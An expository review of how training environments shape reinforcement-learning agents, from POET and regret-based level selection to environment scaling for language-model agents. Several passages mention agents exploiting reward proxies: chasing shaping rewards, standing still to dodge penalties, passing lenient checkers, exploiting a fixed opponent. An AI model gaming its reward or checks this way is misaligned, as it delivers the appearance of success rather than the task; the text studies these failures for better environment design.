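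Most experiments have the convenience of resetting the world after each attempt, whereas an animal or a household robot has to carry on from wherever it ended up. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) compared agents trained with and without resets in small grid worlds, always testing them in the original world. In one task, the agent had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad.

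| Training world | Resets | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No | 0% |
| Static | Yes | 12% |
| Changing by itself | No | 70% |
| Changing by itself | Yes | 95% |

In a static world without resets, agents got stuck in corners or in areas with no food. A world that changes by itself puts the agent in new situations even when the agent does nothing useful. But too much change hurt performance, with agents doing worse when the chance of a random change at each step was 0.5 than when it was 0.1.

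The salad figures probably exaggerate the benefit of change, because the change consisted of ingredients growing more often, which would also make them easier to find. Change still helped in a hunting task that avoids this problem, where deer moved at random.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also tried making the world easier at first. They added tame deer that walked up to the agent, and once the agent had eaten those, only deer that ran away were left. This worked better than giving extra rewards for approaching the next object, which can teach an agent to pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. As in Avida, the agent could succeed early, but here the reward for catching a deer never changed.

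### Would another learner give the same result?

Most of these experiments used a single learning method, and Reda and colleagues warn that other algorithms may respond differently to the same settings. *AutoEnv* (2025) tested ways for language-model agents to learn in 36 environments. In one environment, success ranged from 52% to 88% depending on the method, while in another, every method scored 0%. A study that used only one method could have made the first environment look either moderately hard or easy.

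The learner matters too. A small network of a type that researchers often use for Atari games almost completely failed to train on Procgen's varied levels. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. The effect of irrelevant text also depended on the starting model. When models trained on Sokoban, adding the text improved performance in unfamiliar worlds by about 30% for one version of Llama and 6% for another that had first been trained on expert demonstrations and its own attempts at some of the tasks.

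A stronger learner might not need the helpful feature. Lenski and colleagues knew what the logic function EQU meant, so they wrote a 19-instruction program for it by hand, without rewards for simpler functions. Their result applies to blind mutation, and a learner that can reason about logic may need much less help. Some benefits could even reverse as learners get stronger. Finzi and colleagues found that, with cellular automata, more computing power eventually reduced how much structure a network had to learn from the same rule. Seth and colleagues leave open whether networks with trillions of parameters would escape the plateau they found.

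Better designs can at least separate features that usually change together. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a text game with two rooms and three objects, then increases the rooms to eight, the objects to twelve, or both. Variety is harder to test this way because it has no obvious unit. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that researchers mostly measure variety by surface features, such as the wording of tasks or the tools they involve, which may not match the abilities a model learns. Banyan supports this argument, since a thousand new maps and a thousand new recipe shapes would count as equal variety but teach different things. The right amount of variety or difficulty can also change as a learner improves, which is one reason to let a program choose the levels during training. Experiments with fixed settings can't capture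 this change.

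## Programs that generate their own training environments

When a program generates training environments, its rule for choosing which ones to keep is a hypothesis about which environments produce rich learning. Training agents on the environments it selects tests that hypothesis.

### POET: keep the courses that some walker can partly manage

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that designs obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker senses the ground ahead, earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. The program represents each course as a short list of numbers, including the ranges of gap widths and stump heights and the roughness of the ground. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

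POET maintains a list of pairs, each made up of one course and one neural network that is learning to walk it. The list starts with flat ground and a random network, and the program then repeats three steps:

1. *Generate.* Randomly alter courses whose walkers already score at least 200. Discard a new course if the walker it inherits scores below 50 or above 300 there, and give priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
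2. *Train.* Improve each network on its own course. POET uses evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered copies of a network and moves its weights towards the copies that scored best.
3. *Transfer.* Try the networks on one another's courses, and replace any network that a visitor outperforms.

The limits of 50 and 300 reflect the assumption that a course is rich enough to keep if an existing walker makes some progress on it but has not mastered it.

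Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers needed to train on easier courses first. They took five hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best scores over five attempts per course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then stop at a difficult obstacle, since there is a 100-point penalty for falling but none for standing still.

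A second control started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target course. It often solved courses in the easiest of three classes but failed on the other two. Without transfer, POET itself solved nothing in the hardest class. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching gait. A copy of it was moved to a new course, where it had to stand up to clear stumps. After returning to the flat course, the copy eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the original walker after the same amount of training.

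These controls slightly favor POET. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, while POET itself never had to reach any particular course. The step-by-step control got as much training as POET had used on the target and its ancestors, which leaves out POET's training on branches that didn't lead to the target. The experiment is good evidence that a branching search can reach skills that a straight path misses, but it doesn't show that the branching search needs less training.

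### When the courses run out

The original POET stopped finding new challenges after about 20,000 iterations. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the way the original described courses, using a few kinds of regular obstacle that allow a limited number of combinations. In the new version, a small neural network calculates the height of the ground at each point. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can become more intricate without any preset limit.

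A landscape drawn this way has no gap width or stump height to compare, so the program identifies new kinds of course by how walkers rank on them. It runs all past and present walkers on each course and ranks them by score, counting all very low scores as ties and all very high scores as ties. Two courses are similar if the walkers rank in a similar order on both. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and may come last on flat ground, but it may come first among stumps because it can step over them.

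With five walkers, the ranks become −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Two courses that produce the same order are at distance 0, and two that produce opposite orders are at distance √(1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.58. The calculation doesn't use terrain, so it could work for any environment with a score. But it registers little novelty when skill is purely transitive. If the same walker were best everywhere and the same one second best, most courses would look alike, even if they taught very different things.

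Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that the system eventually solved. Enhanced POET's count was still climbing after 60,000 iterations, although a little more slowly in the second half. The comparison changed both the algorithm and the landscapes, so it can't show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues expect even Enhanced POET to eventually run out of courses that its walker can physically cross.

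They also repeated the controls with PPO, the standard algorithm from earlier sections, as well as evolution strategies. Neither came close to POET on courses from the middle and late parts of its runs, so the earlier failure was not specific to one training method.

POET's walkers tend to be specialists, each good on terrain like its own. The system is not designed to produce one walker that can handle every kind of terrain.

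### Regret: keep the levels where the agent could do much better

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced *unsupervised environment design*, an approach to training a single general agent. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls, the start and the goal in a grid, and a program fills them in. Researchers call each completed version a *level*.

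Two simple rules work badly. Random placement, known as *domain randomisation*, scatters blocks around and hardly ever produces a maze. A generator that earns reward whenever the agent fails soon learns to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead select levels by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's actual score:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, U is the expected score, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy for that level. Regret is zero on levels the agent has mastered and on impossible levels, where even the best policy scores nothing.

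Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, the PAIRED method trains a second agent to stand in for it. The generator builds a level, and both agents attempt it several times. The program estimates regret as the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average. The generator and the second agent receive this number as their reward, while the first agent receives its negative.

Suppose an agent scores 1 minus 0.01 per step if it reaches the goal, and 0 if it fails. If the goal is unreachable, both agents and the generator score 0. If both agents reach it in 20 steps, the generator scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If only the second agent reaches it, the generator scores 0.4 when that takes 60 steps and 0.8 when it takes 20. The generator therefore scores highest with the easiest level that the first agent still fails, and once the first agent learns to solve that level, the generator has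 to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and second agent jointly do as well as they can against the first agent, the first agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. At such an equilibrium, the first agent will also solve every solvable level, provided that success always yields clearly more reward than failure and that some single policy can solve all of those levels. But training may never reach an equilibrium.

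The agent transferred to mazes that people had designed and it had never seen. It solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the hostile generator solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. The rules and kinds of object were the same as in training, so this is transfer between layouts.

PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it places dozens of objects before getting any feedback on the level. Most later methods dropped the trained generator. *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) creates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores the levels with the highest estimates and has the agent practise on them again. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, much as POET does with its courses.

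Without a second agent, these methods must estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its score. One estimate, MaxMC, subtracts the agent's predicted score from the highest score it has achieved on the level, averaged over the steps of an attempt. Another, positive value loss, averages how far results exceeded the agent's predictions and ignores cases where they fell short.

### Learnability: keep the levels that the agent solves about half the time

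Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether these estimates pick useful levels. They measured usefulness by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The factor p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the agent could still improve. The table compares learnability with true regret on a solvable level where success pays 1 and failure pays 0.

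| Success rate p | True regret, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.0196 |

Regret ranks the 2% level first, while learnability ranks the 50% level first, with a score about 13 times that of each of the other two. Learnability is also zero or close to zero for both of the poor environments from earlier sections. A random player always gets the maximum at solitaire Go, so p = 1 and the score is 0. An agent pressing buttons at random opens the 30-press lock about once in a billion attempts, so the lock's score is about a billionth.

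In the main test, a simulated robot had to navigate to a goal using range readings. Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that it often gave high priority to levels the agent had already solved. The researchers suspect that an agent with a limited view of its surroundings can't predict its own score well, which would make both estimates unreliable.

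They also looked at the levels that each method had stored for practice, averaged over training.

| Source of levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selected by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The levels that the regret-based methods collected were easier than random levels and hardly more learnable. Some may have been useful when the program first stored them and become easy later, but an agent learns little by continuing to practise them.

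In a version of the problem with four robots, none of the established regret-based methods outperformed training on random levels. With one robot, every method did about equally well on average over 10,000 random solvable levels, and the methods differed only on each agent's worst levels.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simple alternative that periodically tests the agent on thousands of random levels, then trains it on those with the highest learnability. This produced better results on the worst levels in four sets of environments. In the single-robot problem, an artificial method that ranked levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, and was given only solvable levels did about as well. So regret seems to be a reasonable criterion, but the estimates of it fail. The same ranking did badly once the sample included impossible levels, because the agent's success rate on those is always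 0, which gives them the highest rank.

Learnability gives the highest possible score to a level where the agent has to guess the result of a fair coin toss, because the agent succeeds half the time, even though it can never improve. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this case by considering only deterministic environments that end in success or failure. The formula also gives the same score to an impossible level and one that the agent would solve after a little more practice, since both have p = 0. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection. POET's older filter handles this problem better where partial scores exist, because a walker can score 50 points on a course that no walker has finished.

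### Repairing regret

In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) try to estimate regret better by adding a second term to positive value loss. This term measures how badly a model trained alongside the agent predicts what will happen next. They also introduce *co-learnability*, which is how much the estimated difficulty of other levels falls after the agent trains on a given one. Of the selection rules discussed so far, this is the only one designed to measure transfer directly.

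After 10,000 training updates, TRACED solved 66% of attempts at 12 unfamiliar mazes, and ACCEL solved 54%. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60%, a version of PLR reached 65%, and training on random levels reached 41%. TRACED's improvement over the best older method is therefore mostly in speed. Random levels probably did poorly because scattered blocks seldom look like these mazes. They are a stronger baseline when random generation more often produces levels worth practising.

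The evidence for co-learnability is limited. In a smaller comparison on the same mazes, adding only the prediction term to ACCEL raised the success rate from 49% to 65%, adding only co-learnability lowered it to 40%, and adding both raised it to 70%. On the four-robot problem, Cho and colleagues found that TRACED performed about as well as selection by learnability, but they did only three runs, with about a fifth of the original amount of training.

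In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain that the older estimates favour easy levels because both rise when the agent does well. This keeps out impossible levels, but also levels that the agent rarely solves. Their replacement measures how far the agent's result in an attempt falls short of the best outcome that its predictions implied at some point in that attempt. Since an overconfident agent could also fall short of its predictions on an impossible level, they give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. Their method therefore has the same blind spot as learnability at p = 0.

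They also question the reliance on random levels. In one of their environments, a locked door sometimes blocks the route to the goal, and the agent has to fetch a key first. Most random levels have a way around the door, so the agent can ignore the key. Useful levels become harder to find by chance as the grid gets larger, and replay methods fail. Mead and colleagues return to a trained generator but have it build each level piece by piece as the agent looks around, so the generator gets feedback on its choices sooner. Combined with the new estimate, this approach consistently outperformed the older methods, especially on larger grids.

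The field has not settled on one rule for choosing environments. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues for learnability in driving, where rewards mostly come from rare events such as arriving or crashing. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability, citing its weak correlation with the usual regret estimates.

### Millions and billions of tasks

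Three larger projects tested generators that could draw on a huge space of tasks. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds. Its goals are built from simple relations, such as being near a certain object or keeping an opponent in sight, which can be combined to make a search task, a race or a game of hide-and-seek. The training program filtered out tasks too easy or too hard for the current agent. The final agents had trained on about 3.4 million tasks in 4,000 worlds.

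The XLand agents scored at least some reward on every held-out task that a human could solve. They also coped with hand-designed games they had not trained on, including capture the flag. They transferred much more broadly than Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents, but an agent can score some reward and still play poorly.

AdA, a DeepMind agent described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), faced harder tasks, which could include hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent had several attempts at each unfamiliar task and remembered earlier attempts, so it could experiment and then use what it found. Training drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks and favoured those at the edge of the agent's ability. The agent learned to adapt to new hand-designed tasks about as quickly as human players. The skill that transferred was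 learning by experiment, which a fixed strategy for any one task could not provide.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) moved to two-dimensional physics. Its levels consist of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. After training on tens of millions of random levels, selected for learnability, a single agent could solve some unfamiliar human-designed levels without further training. With a little more training on a particular level, it did much better than an agent trained from scratch, and it solved some levels that ordinary training from scratch could not.

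These results are the best evidence in this line of work that generated variety can produce transfer. But the task counts explain about as little as the number of board positions did for Go, since every new arrangement of the same objects adds to the total. The three projects also used different agents, worlds and tests, so AdA's 25 billion tasks don't show that it had a thousand times more variety than Kinetix. Rutherford and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a simplified grid version of XLand with 3 million tasks. Selecting tasks by learnability beat both replay and random selection, so the choice of tasks mattered even with millions available.

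### Asking a language model what is interesting

A program that selects only for difficulty can go on producing trivial variations forever. There is always another maze that the agent solves half the time. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) hands the problem to a language model:

1. The model reads descriptions of earlier tasks, including ones that agents failed, and proposes a new task that should be both interesting and learnable.
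2. A language model turns the description into a program for a physics simulator, complete with a reward and a test for success.
3. A model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. An agent trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive to guide the next proposal.

Because OMNI-EPIC's language model writes each environment as code, it can introduce objects and rules that nobody listed beforehand. POET could only reshape the ground, PAIRED could only rearrange a start, a goal and some blocks, and Kinetix can only combine a fixed set of parts. OMNI-EPIC's range of possible environments is far larger, but it is still limited by the simulator and robots that people chose, and by which tasks the language model can generate and program correctly.

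The language model learned what counts as interesting from text that people wrote, so relying on its choices reintroduces human judgement. Hughes and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it may well be one for building useful agents. But it is close to circular as an explanation of richness, because a language model can apply the word "interesting" without explaining what makes something interesting.

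The language model's judgments about which tasks are interesting could also be wrong for the learner. Predicting rows of zeros and ones under rule 54 sounds tedious, yet networks learned a good deal of structure from it. A fair test would train one agent on tasks the language model accepts and another on tasks it rejects, then compare them on unfamiliar tasks. The two training sets would be matched so that the agent's success rate before training is the same on both. If the agent trained on the accepted tasks did no better, the language model would be adding variety that people enjoy but that is of little use to an agent.

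## Language-model agents trained across many environments

OMNI-EPIC used a language model to write environments for simulated robots. Laboratories now use a similar method to train language models as *agents*, which call software tools and read the results to do jobs such as changing a flight booking or repairing a program.

### What goes into an environment

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, divides each training task into a problem, an environment and a verification system. For a coding agent, the problem might be a bug report. The environment is a *sandbox*, an isolated computer system where the agent can edit the faulty program and run commands. The verification system is a *checker* that turns the final result into a reward, for example by running tests that the repaired program must pass.

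Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, had language models build environments of this kind for everyday business software:

1. *Find a theme.* A model reads existing collections of tasks and infers what system each one needs. A request to move a flight, for example, needs a booking system.
2. *Write the program.* The model plans the system's data, rules and tools, then writes them as a Python program.
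3. *Test it.* One model calls the tools 100 times, sometimes wrongly on purpose, for instance by deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another judges each response, and the environment needs a pass rate of at least 85%.
4. *Fill it.* A model invents the starting data, then a task that those data make possible.
5. *Write the checker.* A model breaks the task into conditions and writes a function to check each one against the final data. The reward is the share of conditions met, so any route to the right result counts.

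This produced 191 environments with about 19 tools each, at a cost of roughly $1 per environment.

A faulty checker can ruin an environment, because the agent learns whatever the checker rewards. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which generates command-line tasks for agents, admits a task only if a reference solution earns full reward from the task's tests. This filters out tests that reject a correct answer, but tests that also accept a wrong one can still get through.

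### Why supply has become a bottleneck

Generating an environment may cost only a dollar, but many generated environments don't work. *AutoEnv* (2025), the collection of 36 environments from an earlier section, began with 100 themes. Of the environments generated from them, 65 ran properly, produced valid levels and gave a stronger model more reward than a weaker one. The success rate was 60% for themes that a language model wrote alone and 80% for themes that people had reviewed. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried automatic generation and then wrote 400 environments by hand, because the models had trouble producing unambiguous problems and reliable checkers.

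*Micius-Flash* (2026) reports that training data for agents in science and industry remain scarce, and describes environments built from expert-reviewed semiconductor work. The pipeline in *IQuest-Q1* (2026) collects public tools and uses a standard list of occupations to cover many jobs. DeepSeek draws some of its coding environments from its own employees' sessions, keeping those that are very complex or that its model handles badly.

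Slow checking also limits supply. An agent that builds machine-learning systems gets its reward only after the system it built is trained and tested. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, cut the data for each task to between 50 and 200 training examples, which made attempts more than 13 times faster. Laboratories also save time by running environments in parallel. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that can run up to 32,000 at once. That figure measures computing capacity and is weak evidence of variety, since many of the 32,000 may be copies of one another.

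Hand-made environments also become less challenging as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

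Models could make almost no progress on the collection at first, but eight months later the best ones had achieved most of the possible improvement. Astra's two scores also show how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it.

### Adding trajectories, tasks or environments

People use "environment scaling" for several different ways of adding training material. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate them by what a project mainly produces:

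- *Trajectory scaling* adds recorded attempts at much the same tasks under the same rules.
- *Task scaling* adds goals, constraints or starting conditions under the same rules.
- *Environment scaling* adds new sets of rules, which change what the agent can do, what it observes, how the situation develops or what feedback comes back.

EnvScaler produced 191 environments, about 7,000 task scenarios within them, and about 9,000 recordings of a larger model attempting those tasks.

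New code doesn't guarantee a new environment. Two online shops might store their orders in different databases and still give an agent exactly the same replies. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare environments E and E′ from the agent's side:

d(E, E′) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′) )

- z is one step of interaction: what the agent observed, what it did and what feedback it got.
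- H is the number of steps.
- Π is a set of policies used as probes.
- D measures how far apart two probability distributions are.
- "sup" picks out the probe that reveals the largest difference.

The two shops are at distance 0. If one starts requiring a manager's approval for refunds, the distance becomes positive, provided some probe includes a refund request within H steps.

The test can show that two environments are the same for an agent, but a positive distance doesn't mean that the second one teaches anything new. A shop that calls its orders "purchases" would also count as different. But a change of wording can greatly affect a language model's performance. When one *AutoEnv* experiment kept the rules of some environments but reversed the meaning of the displayed words, so that poison might restore health and water reduce it, scores fell by 68.8%.

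The categories are also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues class EnvScaler as environment scaling because it creates new tools and rules. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as "scenario-level scaling", which mainly adds tasks and situations within a shared type of environment.

They argue in a position paper that environment scaling is necessary for general agents, but they don't train any agents to test this. They accept that adding tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work in one stable system, but their argument is about agents that have to cope when the rules change.

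### Changing the number of environments

RLVE provides the cleanest test of how the number of training environments affects learning. Each of its environments is a program that generates problems of adjustable difficulty and checks the answers, for tasks such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding a route that visits every point of a network once. Zeng and colleagues trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with each larger collection containing the smaller ones and all other settings identical. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none had trained on.

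All four models did better on the unfamiliar environments as the collection grew. More data can't explain this, because a single environment can already generate unlimited problems. The result is good evidence of transfer, though the number and variety of environments rose together, so their effects can't be separated. The evidence is also limited to puzzles that the model answers in a single response, without tools. RLVE's 400 environments look more like 400 tasks by Zhang and colleagues' definitions, since the model always reads a problem, writes an answer and gets a score.

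*Agent World Model* (2026) reports a similar trend for agents that use tools. Reinforcement learning on only 10 generated environments made the agent much worse, probably because it overfit to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. Agent World Model's environments also gave better results on two benchmarks than the same number of EnvScaler's, so the number of environments was not the only factor.

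EnvScaler's own curve is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the larger model's recordings. Its scores on two tool-use benchmarks rose with the number of environments, fastest over the first 20. But extra environments apparently also brought extra recordings, so the curve doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Song and colleagues also ranked the environments by how closely their descriptions resembled those in one of the benchmarks. Training on the least similar half worked about as well as training on the most similar half, which suggests that the model learned habits of tool use that transfer to many systems.

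Reinforcement learning without any imitation also helped, but it helped the larger model more. On the same benchmark, BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn, it raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 28.9% to 37.6% and that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 9.8% to 12.1%.

AutoEnv tested whether one learning method suits many environments. Most of the methods rewrite the agent's instructions or program after reviewing its attempts, without changing the language model's weights. The best of eight methods raised the average score from 35.0% to 43.0% on six environments, but the best of four raised it only from 39.4% to 42.4% on all 36. Choosing the best of those four for each environment in hindsight would have given an average of 47.8%.

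The drop in gain from eight points to three fits the idea that no single method suits every environment. But the two experiments also used different language models and different numbers of methods, so the number of environments may not have caused the whole drop. The paper also plots the average gain as environments are added in order from the largest gain to the smallest, but an average taken in that order can't rise.

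### When more environments do not help

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (August 2026) collected 200 environments in which the agent sees images, and trained models on more and more of them with the same total amount of computation. Performance fluctuated as the number of environments grew, and sometimes fell.

They then listed the abilities that each environment exercises and chose 30 environments one at a time, each time adding the one that covered the most new abilities, after penalties for overlap and conflict. Two environments conflict when training on them pushes the network's weights in opposite directions, so that progress in one undoes progress in the other. The table gives the results of a 4-billion-parameter model on environments outside the training pool.

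| Training | Success on one-step problems | Score on problems with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| The same 30, with gradually rising difficulty | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Without the penalty for conflict, the method chose 34 environments and the score on longer problems fell to 6.8, below that of the untrained model, so the choice of environments mattered more than their number. However, because the total computation was fixed, each of the 200 environments got far less training than each of the 30, and the authors acknowledge that some may not have had enough. With more computation, the full collection might work better.

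Images may explain part of the contrast with RLVE. One set of environments had an image version and a text version of the same underlying problems. Compared with separate training in each environment, joint training on all of them lowered the average score by 10.7% with images and by 1.3% with text.

### Changing the difficulty

RLVE also tested difficulty separately from the number of environments. Each environment starts at level 0, and once the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current top level, the program adds a harder level. It eventually drops the easiest levels. The training algorithm discards any problem on which all of the model's attempts earn the same reward, which is a crude way of selecting problems by learnability.

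Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges of difficulty on a sorting task. With only the two easiest levels, the model soon mastered everything and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard to be useful. When they trained on 256 environments together, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Adjusting each environment's difficulty separately beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 for all four models, even though the fixed range included every level that the adjusted environments had reached.

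RLVE then used all 400 environments to continue training a model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. The model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Further training on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computation. However, the model had already trained on the old problems for more than 20,000 GPU hours, so almost any new material might have worked better. A fairer comparison started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning for reasoning. In that test, training with RLVE beat training on a respected collection of 103,000 maths problems by about two points.

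*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (October 2026) uses "environment scaling" to mean making existing environments harder, partly by adding steps that later steps depend on. On one benchmark, this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.67% to 28.57% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 82.86% to 5.71%. Training on these harder environments raised three models' scores by an average of about ten points on each of three benchmarks. The drop in success rates shows that a used-up environment can regain room for improvement without anyone designing a new one. The training gains are weaker evidence that the added difficulty helped, since training on the original versions might also have raised scores.

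Extra complexity can also hurt learning. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching articles about fictional people. Questions that follow a chain of relationships, such as "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice", produced most of the transfer to real search tasks. Adding conditions about people's attributes hurt transfer. If an attribute was rare, the agent could paste the whole question into the search box and get the right article, so it didn't learn to break questions into parts.

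### How much the model already knew

As with Kuhn poker, the main difficulty in interpreting all these results is that a gain may come from something new the model learned in the environment, or from practice at using what it had already learned from text.

SPIRAL trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game, and how much they improved at maths depended on the starting model. Self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.4% to 61.6% on AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already had training in reasoning, stayed at 89.3%. It had little room to improve on AMC-23, but it also gained little on the harder AIME 2025 problems, rising from 39.5% to 40.8%.

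Ordinary instruction tuning can also produce much of the skill at games. Liu and colleagues tested several models against Gemini 2.0 Flash on six games, including three that were not used in self-play training. On average, the base model won 18.7% of its games, the model trained by self-play won 59.5%, and an instruction-tuned model without self-play training won 57.6%.

When two experiments start from the same model, pre-training alone can't explain why one environment produces better results than the other. Liu and colleagues changed only the opponent, and this made a real difference, at least for the model they trained. Performance collapsed when the model trained against random opponents. When it trained against a fixed opponent (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play,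 its win rate stayed between 50% and 53%, and its reasoning improved more.

The same comparison might come out differently with another starting model. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) keeps the reinforcement learning the same and varies the training that comes before it. One copy of OLMo3-7B learned from a varied set of worked solutions and another from a more uniform set, and both then trained in the same RLVE environments. In environments that the worked solutions had not covered, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the copy that started with varied solutions. Someone who saw only the final scores might have attributed this advantage to the environments, when it came from the earlier training.

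Fictional worlds remove one part of the confound, because a model can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist. Kabra and colleagues tested their agents on two matched sets of questions, one about real things and the other a fictional copy. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.6 on the real set and 15.6 on the fictional one, presumably because it could recall some of the real answers. After training in the fictional worlds, it scored 39.1 on the real set and 40.6 on the fictional one. Training on real Wikipedia questions preserved the gap or widened it. Training in the fictional worlds evidently led the model to search more and rely less on memory.

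Even so, the model could already read English and break a question into parts. The obvious control, training a network that has had no pre-training in the same environments, would show only that they are too hard for a beginner. Such a network would almost never write a sensible search query, so, like the agent pressing random buttons at the lock, it would have almost no successes to learn from.
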